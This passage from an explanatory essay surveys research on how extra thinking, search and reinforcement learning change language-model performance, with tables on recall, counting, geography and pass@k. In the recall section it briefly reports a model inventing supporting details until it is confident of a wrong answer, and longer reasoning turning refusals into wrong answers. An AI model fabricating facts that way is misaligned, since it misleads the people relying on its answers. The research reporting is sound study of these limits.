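| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

More effort let the model handle larger problems. At low effort, the answers to the two wordings began to disagree at 1,024 people, while medium and high effort stayed nearly perfect. With 2,048 people, high effort still scored 94% on the original wording. On the reworded problems it scored 65%, no better than with no thinking, even though the model wrote about 16,600 thinking tokens per question and no answer reached the token limit.

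The test allows a shortcut, so it does not measure long chains of inference. Each person at the end of the line appears in only one statement, which shows which end they are at. A model that finds that statement can answer without reconstructing the order. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the statements at 2,048 people, so they do not attribute the result to length alone. Still, the result shows that much more thinking can leave accuracy near chance on a problem that is easy in principle, when only the wording has changed.

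A second model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, illustrates the dispute over Apple's puzzles. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, it correctly answered 100% of the original problems it finished and 99.6% of the reworded ones it finished. Counting unfinished answers as wrong, it scored 87.0% and 79.1%. Nearly all its failures came from running out of tokens. When GPT-5.4 failed, it had finished its answer but got it wrong.

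### Whether stronger models gain more from thinking

Spelling puzzles are a useful test of whether ability and thinking time are complements, because even the best models have much room to improve. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 daily Spelling Bee puzzles from the New York Times. The player gets seven letters and must list as many words as possible that use only those letters and include one particular letter. Tuck and Verma scored each list from 0 to 1 with F1, which combines the share of listed words that are valid with the share of valid words that are listed.

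The tests covered five open Qwen3 models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with thinking budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. GPT-5-mini always thinks and accepts only effort levels, which were treated as equivalent to the three budgets. For the other models, the table compares each model's score without thinking to its score at its best thinking budget. The last column gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that thinking closed, the same measure used for search on MATH-500.

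| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.048 | 0.187 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.059 | 0.235 | 19% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.060 | 0.289 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B (3B active) | 0.072 | 0.310 | 26% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.116 | 0.343 | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.360 | 0.680 | 50% |

Turning thinking on helped every model, and the 4B model with thinking scored higher than the 32B model without it. But the stronger models gained more, as they would if thinking and ability were complements. In Liu and colleagues' search experiments, the weaker Qwen models gained more, but the largest Qwen model had little room to improve on MATH-500.

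Extra budget had more uneven effects. The 4B and 8B models did about as well with 4,000 tokens as with 16,000. The 14B model got steadily worse as the budget grew. The 32B model improved by 0.033 between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which is small compared with the variation between puzzles, and did not improve further. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0.633 to 0.680 between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.684 to 0.761 at the corresponding levels of effort.

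None of the smaller Qwen models reached the best score of the next larger one at any budget. Each therefore seems to have a ceiling in this experiment, although a fourfold range of budgets is too narrow to be sure. Size alone does not explain the scores either. The commercial models scored about twice as high as the best Qwen model, and their developers do not publish enough details to show why.

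The 30B model's results were odd. It scored 0.058 with 4,000 thinking tokens, less than with no thinking, and 0.310 with 8,000. The model is a mixture of experts, which stores many parameters but uses only some of them for each token, in this case about 3 billion. Tuck and Verma suggest that a model with so few active parameters needs more steps to compensate, which would make thinking a substitute for size. But the 4B model uses about as many parameters per token and gained nothing from the same increase. The researchers cut off the 30B model's thinking at the limit and asked for an answer, so it may simply have needed more than 4,000 tokens to finish.

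Thinking helped mainly by removing invalid words from the lists, especially for the smaller models, and less by finding new ones. The 32B model still found only 23% of the valid words. Tuck and Verma think the 14B model got worse because, with more time, it produced more plausible candidates without checking them any better. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed fewer words when it thought, and more of them were right.

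However, stronger models do not always gain from thinking longer. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) tested two very large models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that its creators also divided into 171 guided subtasks. The models were alias3-max, which has 800 billion parameters and comes from his own company, Alias Robotics, and Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion. Each model ran once with thinking at maximum effort and once with thinking turned off.

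| Model | Subtasks, thinking on | Subtasks, thinking off | Complete challenges, thinking on | Complete challenges, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias3-max | 97 of 171 | 96 of 171 | 17 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 93 of 171 | 93 of 171 | 14 of 40 | 14 of 40 |

Thinking barely changed the number of subtasks solved. With thinking, alias3-max completed four more challenges, which might suggest that thinking helps a model solve a whole problem, an effect that a count of subtasks would miss. But each result comes from one attempt with one random seed, and a difference of four out of 40 could easily be chance. Mistral Large 4 showed no change on either count.

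The test also allowed only five steps per subtask. A hacker learns about a system mostly by trying things and seeing how it responds, and thinking longer between steps does not give a model more chances to do this.

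## Tests that separate missing knowledge from missing thought

Some tasks, like the hacking challenges, need information that thinking alone cannot supply. Given enough time to think, anyone can work out whether 8,051 is a prime number, but not a stranger's birthday.

This suggests the hypothesis that thinking longer helps a model reason from what it already knows but cannot supply facts it never stored. If so, a weaker model can make up for poor inference by thinking longer, but not for missing facts, and scores on tests of pure recall should reach a limit that more thinking does not raise.

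Some results would count against the hypothesis, or at least narrow it. A model might derive a fact it never stored from facts it did store. Thinking might also improve recall, so that a model fails a question when it answers immediately but gets it right after a few hundred tokens. Its quick answers would then understate what it has stored.

### Why thinking cannot create an arbitrary fact

The hypothesis has a mathematical form, which Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove as a theorem. They consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where the correct answer is equally likely to be any of m candidates and no other fact gives a clue. Let I be the amount of information about the answer that the trained model carries. A method of thinking may query the model as often as it likes, but everything it reads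 comes from the model, so its final answer cannot carry more information than I. It follows that

chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log m.

A birthday has 365 possible values, so m is 365. If the training text contained nothing about the person, I is zero and the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since a random guess is wrong 99.7% of the time. The formula contains no term for compute, so thinking longer cannot lower the 88% minimum.

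The theorem covers only facts without a pattern. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem's wording, so a model that fails has enough information but too little computation or skill. Likewise, merge sort in Chaubard's example is hard to discover but not arbitrary, so the theorem does not rule out finding it. Zhao and colleagues call questions about patternless facts information-limited and questions like the other two compute-limited. Only experiments can show how many real questions belong to each type.

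### Fourteen models answering from memory

Zhao and colleagues gave 14 reasoning models questions from three benchmarks, without access to outside sources. SimpleQA contains short questions about obscure facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric contains questions that resemble ordinary web searches. FRAMES combines several facts in one question, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They varied the thinking budget and counted correct answers, wrong answers and refusals.

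For most models, more thinking barely changed the number of correct answers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy at the two levels was almost the same on all three tests. On FRAMES, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models showed the clearest gains, improving by over 6 points on SimpleQA between 256 and 1,024 tokens, with no further gains after that. At 256 tokens, they often ran out of tokens before finishing.

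Longer thinking mainly changed how willing the models were to answer, and it often made wrong answers more common. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Questions that gpt-oss-20b had declined at low effort accounted for 95% of its new wrong answers. Two other models gave fewer wrong answers after more thinking, but mostly because they declined more often. For Grok-3 mini, 93% of the SimpleQA answers that stopped being wrong became refusals.

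An example from gpt-oss-20b shows how this can happen. The model first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also cite as evidence that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but 17% of the way through at high effort. These percentages are weaker evidence than the invented details, because the high-effort chains had more than eight times as many tokens, so the wrong answer appeared later in absolute terms.

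Taking a majority vote over 15 answers per question did not change o3-mini's accuracy. Voting did reduce wrong answers for all five models tested, mainly by turning them into refusals.

### Facts that a little thinking recovers

All of those comparisons start from a model that already thinks. Zhao and colleagues also compared models with thinking off and on, using the lowest thinking setting for most of them, and the results look quite different.

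| Model | SimpleQA, no thinking | SimpleQA, thinking | FRAMES, no thinking | FRAMES, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 17.0% |

GPT-5 doubled its SimpleQA score with fewer than 500 tokens of thinking on average. Only part of the gain came from attempting more questions, since its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 45% without thinking to 74% with it. Thinking also doubled the two Qwen models' scores on FRAMES, where a model can combine facts it already has, but it didn't improve their SimpleQA scores. Even with thinking, both scored far below GPT-5 without thinking on SimpleQA, as we would expect if they had never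 stored most of the facts.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Google researchers Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested separately whether each of 13 models had stored them and could recall them. To test storage, they showed the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it continue the passage or answer a direct question, without thinking. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two in reverse. For example, a model had to say where the band Oasis played its first gig and also name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

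Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested but, without thinking, could not recall 25 to 33% of them. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most with obscure facts and reverse questions. Larger models stored more facts but did not necessarily recall them better.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if the model answers all four questions. The passage also makes the storage tests easy, and developers are likely to train on Wikipedia. Models would probably store fewer facts from a less prominent source.

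A few facts failed the storage test but became answerable with thinking. A model may have derived these without ever storing them, though Calderon and colleagues caution that lucky guesses or a missed sign of storage could also explain them. Such cases were less common than recovered facts.

Thinking helps even with questions that have no steps to work through, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes this to two mechanisms. Writing related facts can help the model recall the right one, much as a person remembers a name by thinking of where they heard it. The extra tokens also give the model room for computation, whatever their content. The second mechanism seems to conflict with the older experiment in which writing only dots did not help a model, but that experiment did not test recall of facts. If the model invents a related fact along the way, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

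Models do not use thinking for recall as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a simple cue raised gpt-oss-20b's recall by 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of trivia questions, and that reinforcement learning improved recall further. How much a model can recall by thinking therefore depends on its training as well as its stored knowledge. These results are consistent with a narrower form of the hypothesis. Thinking can reach stored facts that a quick answer misses, but the gains end early, after a few hundred tokens in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

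### Hints in the middle of a failed attempt

Most hard problems need both facts and inference, so a wrong answer does not show which was missing. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, tried to distinguish missing facts from failed inference by stopping a model partway through a problem and changing what happened next. They tested eight small models of up to 14 billion parameters on 93 competition mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond without its multiple-choice options. Each model tried each problem 16 times. For each model, they kept the problems it solved in 25 to 75% of its tries, then generated continuations from intermediate points in those attempts, 272,000 in total.

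Most of the continuations tested the effect of second thoughts. Wherever a model wrote a word such as "wait" or "hmm", the researchers ran eight continuations from that word and eight from just before it with all such words banned. The smallest models wrote these words often, but their success rate improved little as a result. The benefit grew with model size and was concentrated at points from which at least one continuation succeeded anyway. Reconsidering made the model more reliable at reaching solutions it could already find.

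For the other continuations, the researchers stopped failed attempts 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through and added a short text. One version prompted the model to reflect, for example with "Wait, let me double-check." Another gave a hint written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, which had solved the problem first and was told not to reveal the answer. A third, used as a control, gave a hint for an unrelated problem. At points from which none of eight ordinary continuations had succeeded, the unrelated hints did almost nothing, the prompts to reflect helped a little, and the relevant hints helped much more. Such points were more common in science than in mathematics, which fits the idea that science problems depend more on particular facts.

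Lee and colleagues call these dead ends knowledge bottlenecks, meaning that the model can't reliably get at the information it needs. The dead ends are weak evidence that the information was absent. When the researchers had Qwen3-4B generate 64 continuations from each of 76 such points, 28 of the points produced at least one success. Relevant hints still helped much more than prompts to reflect at those 28 points, so the comparison between hints and reflection holds even though the label is too strong.

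The choice of problems is another difficulty. If the failed attempts came from the filtered problems, as the set-up suggests, the same model solved each of those problems from scratch at least a quarter of the time. At a success rate of one quarter, eight fresh attempts would include at least one correct answer 90% of the time. In these cases the model probably had the facts it needed, and the failed attempt led it away from them.

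The hints also contained more than facts. For mathematics, they described the main strategy or the direction of the derivation, which a stronger model had worked out. The experiment therefore shows that outside help rescues attempts that further thinking mostly fails to rescue, but it doesn't show how much of that help was knowledge.

Larger models also made better use of the hints, even though smaller models have more gaps to fill. Information and ability were therefore complements in this experiment.

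### Geography with and without reasoning

A benchmark with both recall and inference tasks allows a simpler comparison. *GeoBenchLLM* (Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues, 2026) assembles 17 sets of geographical questions and sorts them into knowledge, reasoning and application. It compares Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, run with and without thinking, against OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 20 and 120 billion. The table shows some of the results.

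| Task | Type | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a place's coordinates | Knowledge | 39% | 43% | 72% |
| Yes/no questions about places | Knowledge | 64% | 67% | 73% |
| Chinese school examination questions | Reasoning | 77% | 82% | 79% |
| Infer a direction through several steps | Reasoning | 23% | 53% | 64% |
| Find the shortest route through several points | Application | 4% | 62% | 57% |

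Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score by 58 points on the hardest route-finding task and by 4 points on coordinates. With thinking, it beat the 120B model on five of the ten reasoning and application sets. Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues put the average gap between the thinking model and the largest models at about 24% for knowledge, 13% for reasoning and 18% for application.

These averages exaggerate how well thinking replaced size, because the gpt-oss models ran only with low thinking budgets. That limit matters most on the reasoning and application tasks, where thinking helps most. Comparing Qwen3-8B with itself avoids this problem and shows much the same contrast, although thinking had mixed effects on knowledge questions with numerical answers, cutting the model's typical error on one set to a third and more than doubling it on another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress,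 likewise finds that reasoning models barely improve on GeoBench, a different benchmark despite its name.

### A task with nothing to look up

Thinking can also fail when no facts are missing. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas, and asked how many there were. The task requires no outside knowledge, and the whole row is in view. In theory, a transformer that writes out its steps can count. Dai and Fan lengthened the row and recorded how long it could get before each model's answers were wrong at least half the time.

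Counting accuracy stayed near perfect up to a limit and then collapsed over a short range. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. The limit varied with the symbols used. One model counted 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by a section sign.

Dai and Fan could compare the same model with reasoning on and off for 77 models. The median change in the limit was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Seven models raised their limit by more than half. Sixteen of the 77 had run out of tokens, so Dai and Fan gave those models four times the budget, but the median change rose only from zero to one item.

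They also classified 697 written counts that ended in failure, with help from a language model.

| What went wrong in the written count | Cases |
|---|---|
| Recounted until the tokens ran out | 140 |
| Listed items but stopped at a round number | 125 |
| Named a number before counting, or described checks without doing them | 104 |
| Kept listing items past the true end | 96 |
| Counted in groups and got the last group's size wrong | 95 |
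| Applied a correct formula to a number it had not measured | 56 |
| Never delivered its result as an answer | 55 |
| Counted an inaccurate copy of the row | 26 |

In many of these cases the model was counting its own list, and nothing tied that list to the row in the prompt. Dai and Fan argue that a written total helps only if the model can find the place it refers to. If a model writes "37" partway along a row of identical letters, it cannot find the thirty-seventh letter again. Tasks with distinguishable items do not have this problem. Claude Sonnet 5, whose counting limit was 89, followed chains of about 300 links in which each word pointed to another. In a task that required tracking objects as they swapped places, reasoning raised the limit by a median factor of 4.6.

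Counting is an artificial task, and repeated measurements can differ by 20 to 30%. Still, the counting limit tends to be higher in models with more parameters (a correlation of 0.69 across 103 models), while thinking usually doesn't change it. For this ability, extra test-time compute does not substitute for whatever larger models have, even though the model has every fact it needs.

### What a lookup tool changes

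The theorem about arbitrary facts assumes that the model has no outside source. That assumption no longer holds when the model can search, which changes the value of extra thinking. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require finding obscure and scattered information. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change accuracy but raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points. With search, the model could use more test-time compute to gather new information, and accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% while wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%.

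Lee and colleagues' results suggest why access alone is not enough. They built a tool that let Qwen3-4B ask stronger models short questions without showing them the original problem. They tested several ways of using outside help on 1,158 problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. The table gives each system's pass@8.

| System | pass@8 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 21.2% |
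| Qwen3-4B with the question tool but no training in its use | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to search Wikipedia | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B asking one question before it starts thinking | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-14B alone | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to ask questions while it thinks | 46.0% |

Access to the tool alone added about 3 points, and training the model to use it added more than 20. The trained model reasoned first, then queried the tool about the step where it was stuck. In one physics problem, it identified its result as implausibly small and queried how to calculate the drag on a cylinder. The reply gave the correct area to use, and the model found its own mistake. Where the trained model chose to query the tool, doing so raised its chance of success by 5.3 percentage points on average, while more thinking brought essentially no improvement.

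Asking a stronger model helps more than searching Wikipedia partly because the model can explain a method as well as state a fact. Lee and colleagues checked that the model's replies did not simply give the answers away. When Qwen3-4B answered without thinking, including a reply with the question raised its accuracy only from 10.2% to 12.2%.

A model that can look things up needs fewer stored facts, but it must recognise what it is missing, ask for it precisely and use the reply. Training improved those skills in a 4B model. Larger models still made better use of the same hints, so access to facts may help a strong model more than a weak one, even though the weak one has more to look up.

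Tools also depend on the model passing them the right data. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool call, without counting them. One copied exactly up to 420 items and the other up to 448. Beyond that, one dropped whole blocks and the other duplicated them, so even a perfect counting program would have returned the wrong total. A tool that reads the original input avoids this error.

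## Comparisons of models before and after reasoning training

Most reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought by training on their own attempts. Comparing a model before and after this training is cleaner than comparing a small model with a large one, because both versions have the same size and pretraining. If the earlier version can match the later one by making more attempts, test-time compute can substitute for this kind of training.

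### Learning from attempts that pass a check

*What Broke & Why*, a 2026 book of lessons from such training, starts from the fact that people can often check the answer to a problem even when they cannot demonstrate how to solve it. Its examples are comparing a mathematical result with the known one and running code against tests. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model tries each problem several times without being shown a solution, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then changes the parameters to make the right attempts more likely.

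GRPO, the standard algorithm, weights each attempt by comparing its score with those of other attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. After enough rounds, a problem that took the model four tries on average may take one.

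If all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the average, so every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore have no effect on the model. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success.

Reasoning training might only make a model quicker at problems it could already solve, or it might let it solve new ones. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by measuring pass@k for large k. If training only makes known solutions easier to find, the original model should catch up given enough attempts.

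### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they compared base models, which had only been through pretraining, with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The base models were Qwen2.5 models of 7B to 32B and an 8B Llama. On all six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming and pictures, although there the comparison started from models that developers had already tuned to follow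 instructions.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several stages. The table gives its scores on MATH-500 and on 821 competition problems held out from training.

| Training steps | Competition problems, pass@1 | Competition problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
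| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 training steps. Over the next 300, accuracy on the competition problems rose 3 points with one attempt but fell 4 points with 256. MATH-500 is not very informative at 256 attempts because the base model already solves nearly all of it.

Training can raise a model's average score while making some problems practically unsolvable for it. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on each of two problems, and picks the right one 60% of the time on the first and 2% of the time on the second. If training sharpened these probabilities by raising each to the fourth power and rescaling, the success rate would rise to 84% on the first problem and fall to about one in 5.8 million on the second. The average score would rise from 31% to 42%, but only the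 first problem would still be solvable in practice. Yue and colleagues found a similar shift on Minerva, where after training more problems had success rates near 100% and more had a rate of zero.

The paper also lists the problems each model solved at least once. On AIME24, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the model solved 23 before training and 20 after, including one it had not solved before.

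Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k on AIME. Answers in that contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one about 64% of the time in 1,024 attempts, the largest number used on this test. To limit this problem, Yue and colleagues removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and read the chains of thought behind rare successes on the rest. Of six such problems with a clear verdict, the base model had at least one valid chain for five. The trained model had one for four out of six. The programming results are more reliable because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

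They also argue that the trained model's solutions were already probable under the base model. The evidence is 16 answers from each model to each of two problems. It also relies on an average over every token, which could hide a single unlikely step that the solution depends on.

The base model's pass@256 on the competition problems was 59 points above its pass@1. Models trained with each of six algorithms closed only 23% to 30% of that gap when given one attempt. A user with a perfect checker would have done better by giving the untrained model 256 attempts than by giving a trained model one, but for a user with no checker, the trained model was better.

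### Matching a trained model without training or a checker

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning from a base model by changing only how they sampled its answers. They reasoned that if this training mostly sharpens the model's existing output distribution, they could sharpen it directly. They aimed to sample whole texts in proportion to the fourth power of the probability that the model gives each one.

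Developers already sharpen a model's choice of each token by lowering its temperature setting, but sharpening the probabilities of whole texts gives a different result. For example, a model might be able to write only three texts, one that begins with A and has a probability of 40%, and two that begin with B and have 30% each. Sharpening the choice of first token favours B by 84% to 16%, because B's total is larger. Sharpening whole texts picks the one that begins with A 61% of the time, because it is the most likely single text. In reasoning, sharpening whole texts helps the model avoid a likely opening that leads only to mediocre continuations.

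No program can compute this exactly, because it would have to consider every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it. After the model writes 192 tokens, the program picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions and tends to keep the more probable one. It does this ten times before the model writes the next 192 tokens. On MATH-500, the method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer.

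The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after GRPO training on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, whole-text sharpening | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

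The base model came within 4 points of the trained one on MATH-500, but lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, closed two thirds of the original 29-point gap. The ninefold increase in tokens added 6 points. On HumanEval the base model led by six problems, possibly because training on mathematics transferred poorly to code. Results for a third model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, seem to overstate the benefit of sampling. Reinforcement learning hardly improved that model on MATH-500 and cut its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the training run probably went wrong.

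Whole-text sharpening avoided the drop in pass@k at large k that Yue and colleagues saw after training. Its pass@k on MATH-500 stayed above the trained model's and matched the base model's at large k, but this comparison counts each sharpened answer as one attempt despite the extra compute it requires. These results support the view that short reinforcement learning runs on small models mainly produce gains that test-time compute can also produce. As in Snell and colleagues' comparison, however, the stronger model was limited to one answer while the weaker one used more test-time compute.

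### Problems that come within reach after training

Other studies have found that models can learn tasks their starting versions never solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the starting model's pass@k was zero on some families of programming problems, so training that rewarded only fully correct programs had nothing to reinforce. Training therefore began with partial credit, based on the share of tests each program passed. After this warm-up, the model still passed all the tests less than 1% of the time, but that was enough for training to continue with rewards only for fully correct programs. The model made no visible progress for about 450 steps, then found the key strategy, and its pass@k rose by nearly 100 points.

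This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen abilities a model already has, since no teacher supplied the strategy. But the result required long practice on related problems and a program that could recognise partly correct answers. Such partial credit is not available for a mathematics problem checked only by its final number.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a broader gain. Its 27B model learned to turn descriptions of programs into precise conditions that a computer can check. The researchers used about 300 test problems to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, which followed training on examples.

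| Outcome within 256 attempts | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solved only after reinforcement learning | 33 |
| Solved only before reinforcement learning | 1 |
| Solved by neither version | 10 |

The trained model solved 88.2% of the problems with 8 attempts, more than the 85.7% that the starting model solved with 256. The gap between the models at equal attempts shrank from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had almost no problems left to solve.

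Longer training may also help. The ProRL method continues reinforcement learning for many more steps than usual, and *AuXSpec* mentions a report that prolonged training expands the set of solvable problems most when the starting model is weak. But according to *BroRL* (2025), more steps alone eventually stop helping. *BroRL* continued training a model that had already levelled off under ProRL. With 16 attempts per problem, the usual ProRL setting, the model's mathematics score was 62.1% after 56 hours and 62.0% after 134 hours. With 512 attempts per problem, it reached 62.9% in 123 hours.

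Larger groups probably helped because they catch rarer successes. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 16 attempts contain a success 1.6% of the time and 512 attempts 40% of the time. Here, the test-time compute used during training determines what the model can learn. But the gain was under one point, and a higher score alone does not show whether the model can solve problems it could not solve before. When Yue and colleagues raised the group from 8 to 32 attempts, pass@k improved slightly and the base model still overtook the trained one.

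Cai and colleagues gave each of five models 256 attempts per problem and picked out 20 problems that the model could barely solve or had just failed to solve. A stronger model, acting as a teacher, wrote worked solutions to those problems. The smaller model trained on the solutions and then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times. Across AIME24, AIME25 and MATH-500, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. The gain shows that training on surprisingly few examples can expand the range of problems a model can solve, though part of it is due to the teacher.

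*Where RL Breaks* (2026) argues that longer training and well-chosen problems can take a model further, but that the base model still sets the limit, because reinforcement learning builds new strategies only from skills the model already has. Its method finds the points in an attempt where training keeps failing and tries to supply the missing skill with a little more pretraining. On this view, pretraining and reinforcement learning complement each other. The sudden jump in *RL Grokking Recipe* is compatible with this, since the model may already have had every component of the strategy without having combined them.

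### What a finite number of failures can show

These studies disagree partly about what "cannot solve" means. Researchers count a problem as unsolvable when the model fails every attempt, usually 256 and sometimes 1,024. At 95% confidence, 256 failures rule out only success rates above about 1.2%, and 1,024 failures rule out only those above about 0.3%. Yue and colleagues' trained model may still be able to solve the AIME24 problems it seemed to lose in training, but less often than before.

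In *AuXSpec*, the starting model failed all 256 attempts on 33 of about 300 test problems. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time, so one such failure could be bad luck. Getting 33 that way would take more than 400 problems with a 1% success rate, which is more than the whole test contains. The starting model's success rate must therefore be well below 1% on most of the 33.

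Epoch AI's view is that reinforcement learning opens up tasks that no amount of test-time compute can reach. This is best read as a claim about affordable compute, because no number of failures can show that a success rate is zero. If training raises a success rate from 0.01% to 50%, one attempt after training has the same chance of success as about 7,000 attempts before it. Whether the earlier model counts as incapable depends on what 7,000 attempts cost and on whether a checker can find the right one.

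Newer, better base models also give reinforcement learning more successful attempts to reinforce, even if those successes are rare. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tests a new base model with many independent attempts because single scores vary so much. It adds that two other recent base models, from Alibaba and Nvidia, can solve difficult tasks even when they seldom succeed.

### Turning thinking into ability

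Distillation avoids the shortage of successful attempts by taking them from a stronger model. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 worked solutions from its 671B model R1. Yue and colleagues found that the 7B distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Liu and colleagues compared the distilled model with other 7B models, including one that searched with the help of a 72B verifier.

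| Model | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7B model, one answer | 76.8% | 13.3% |
| Ordinary 7B model, search with a 72B verifier | 91.0% | 36.7% |
| 7B model after reinforcement learning (SimpleRL-Zero), one answer | 77.2% | 33.3% |
| 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one answer | 92.4% | 63.3% |

On MATH-500, search did about as well as distillation. On the harder AIME24, the distilled model solved 19 of 30 problems and the model using search solved 11. Some of that difference comes from the verifier's mistakes. Search did at least as well as reinforcement learning on both tests, so for these small models extra test-time compute could replace self-training but not distillation from a much stronger teacher.

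The distilled model still uses test-time compute, because it has learned to write long chains of thought itself. Adding search raised its scores to 95.2% and 83.3%, close to R1's 97.3% and 79.8% with single answers. A distilled 1.5B model with search scored 91.6% and 63.3%, almost the same as the distilled 7B model answering once. Distillation improved the small models, and search could then make up for a difference in size between them.

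A developer can also train a model on its own solutions. If the model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a checker can pick out the successful solution. The developer then trains the model on that solution until it solves such problems half the time. The model's parameters now store what it previously took 100 attempts to find, so the next user needs only a couple of attempts. The developer can then use the same compute on harder problems and repeat the process, which reinforcement learning does continuously.

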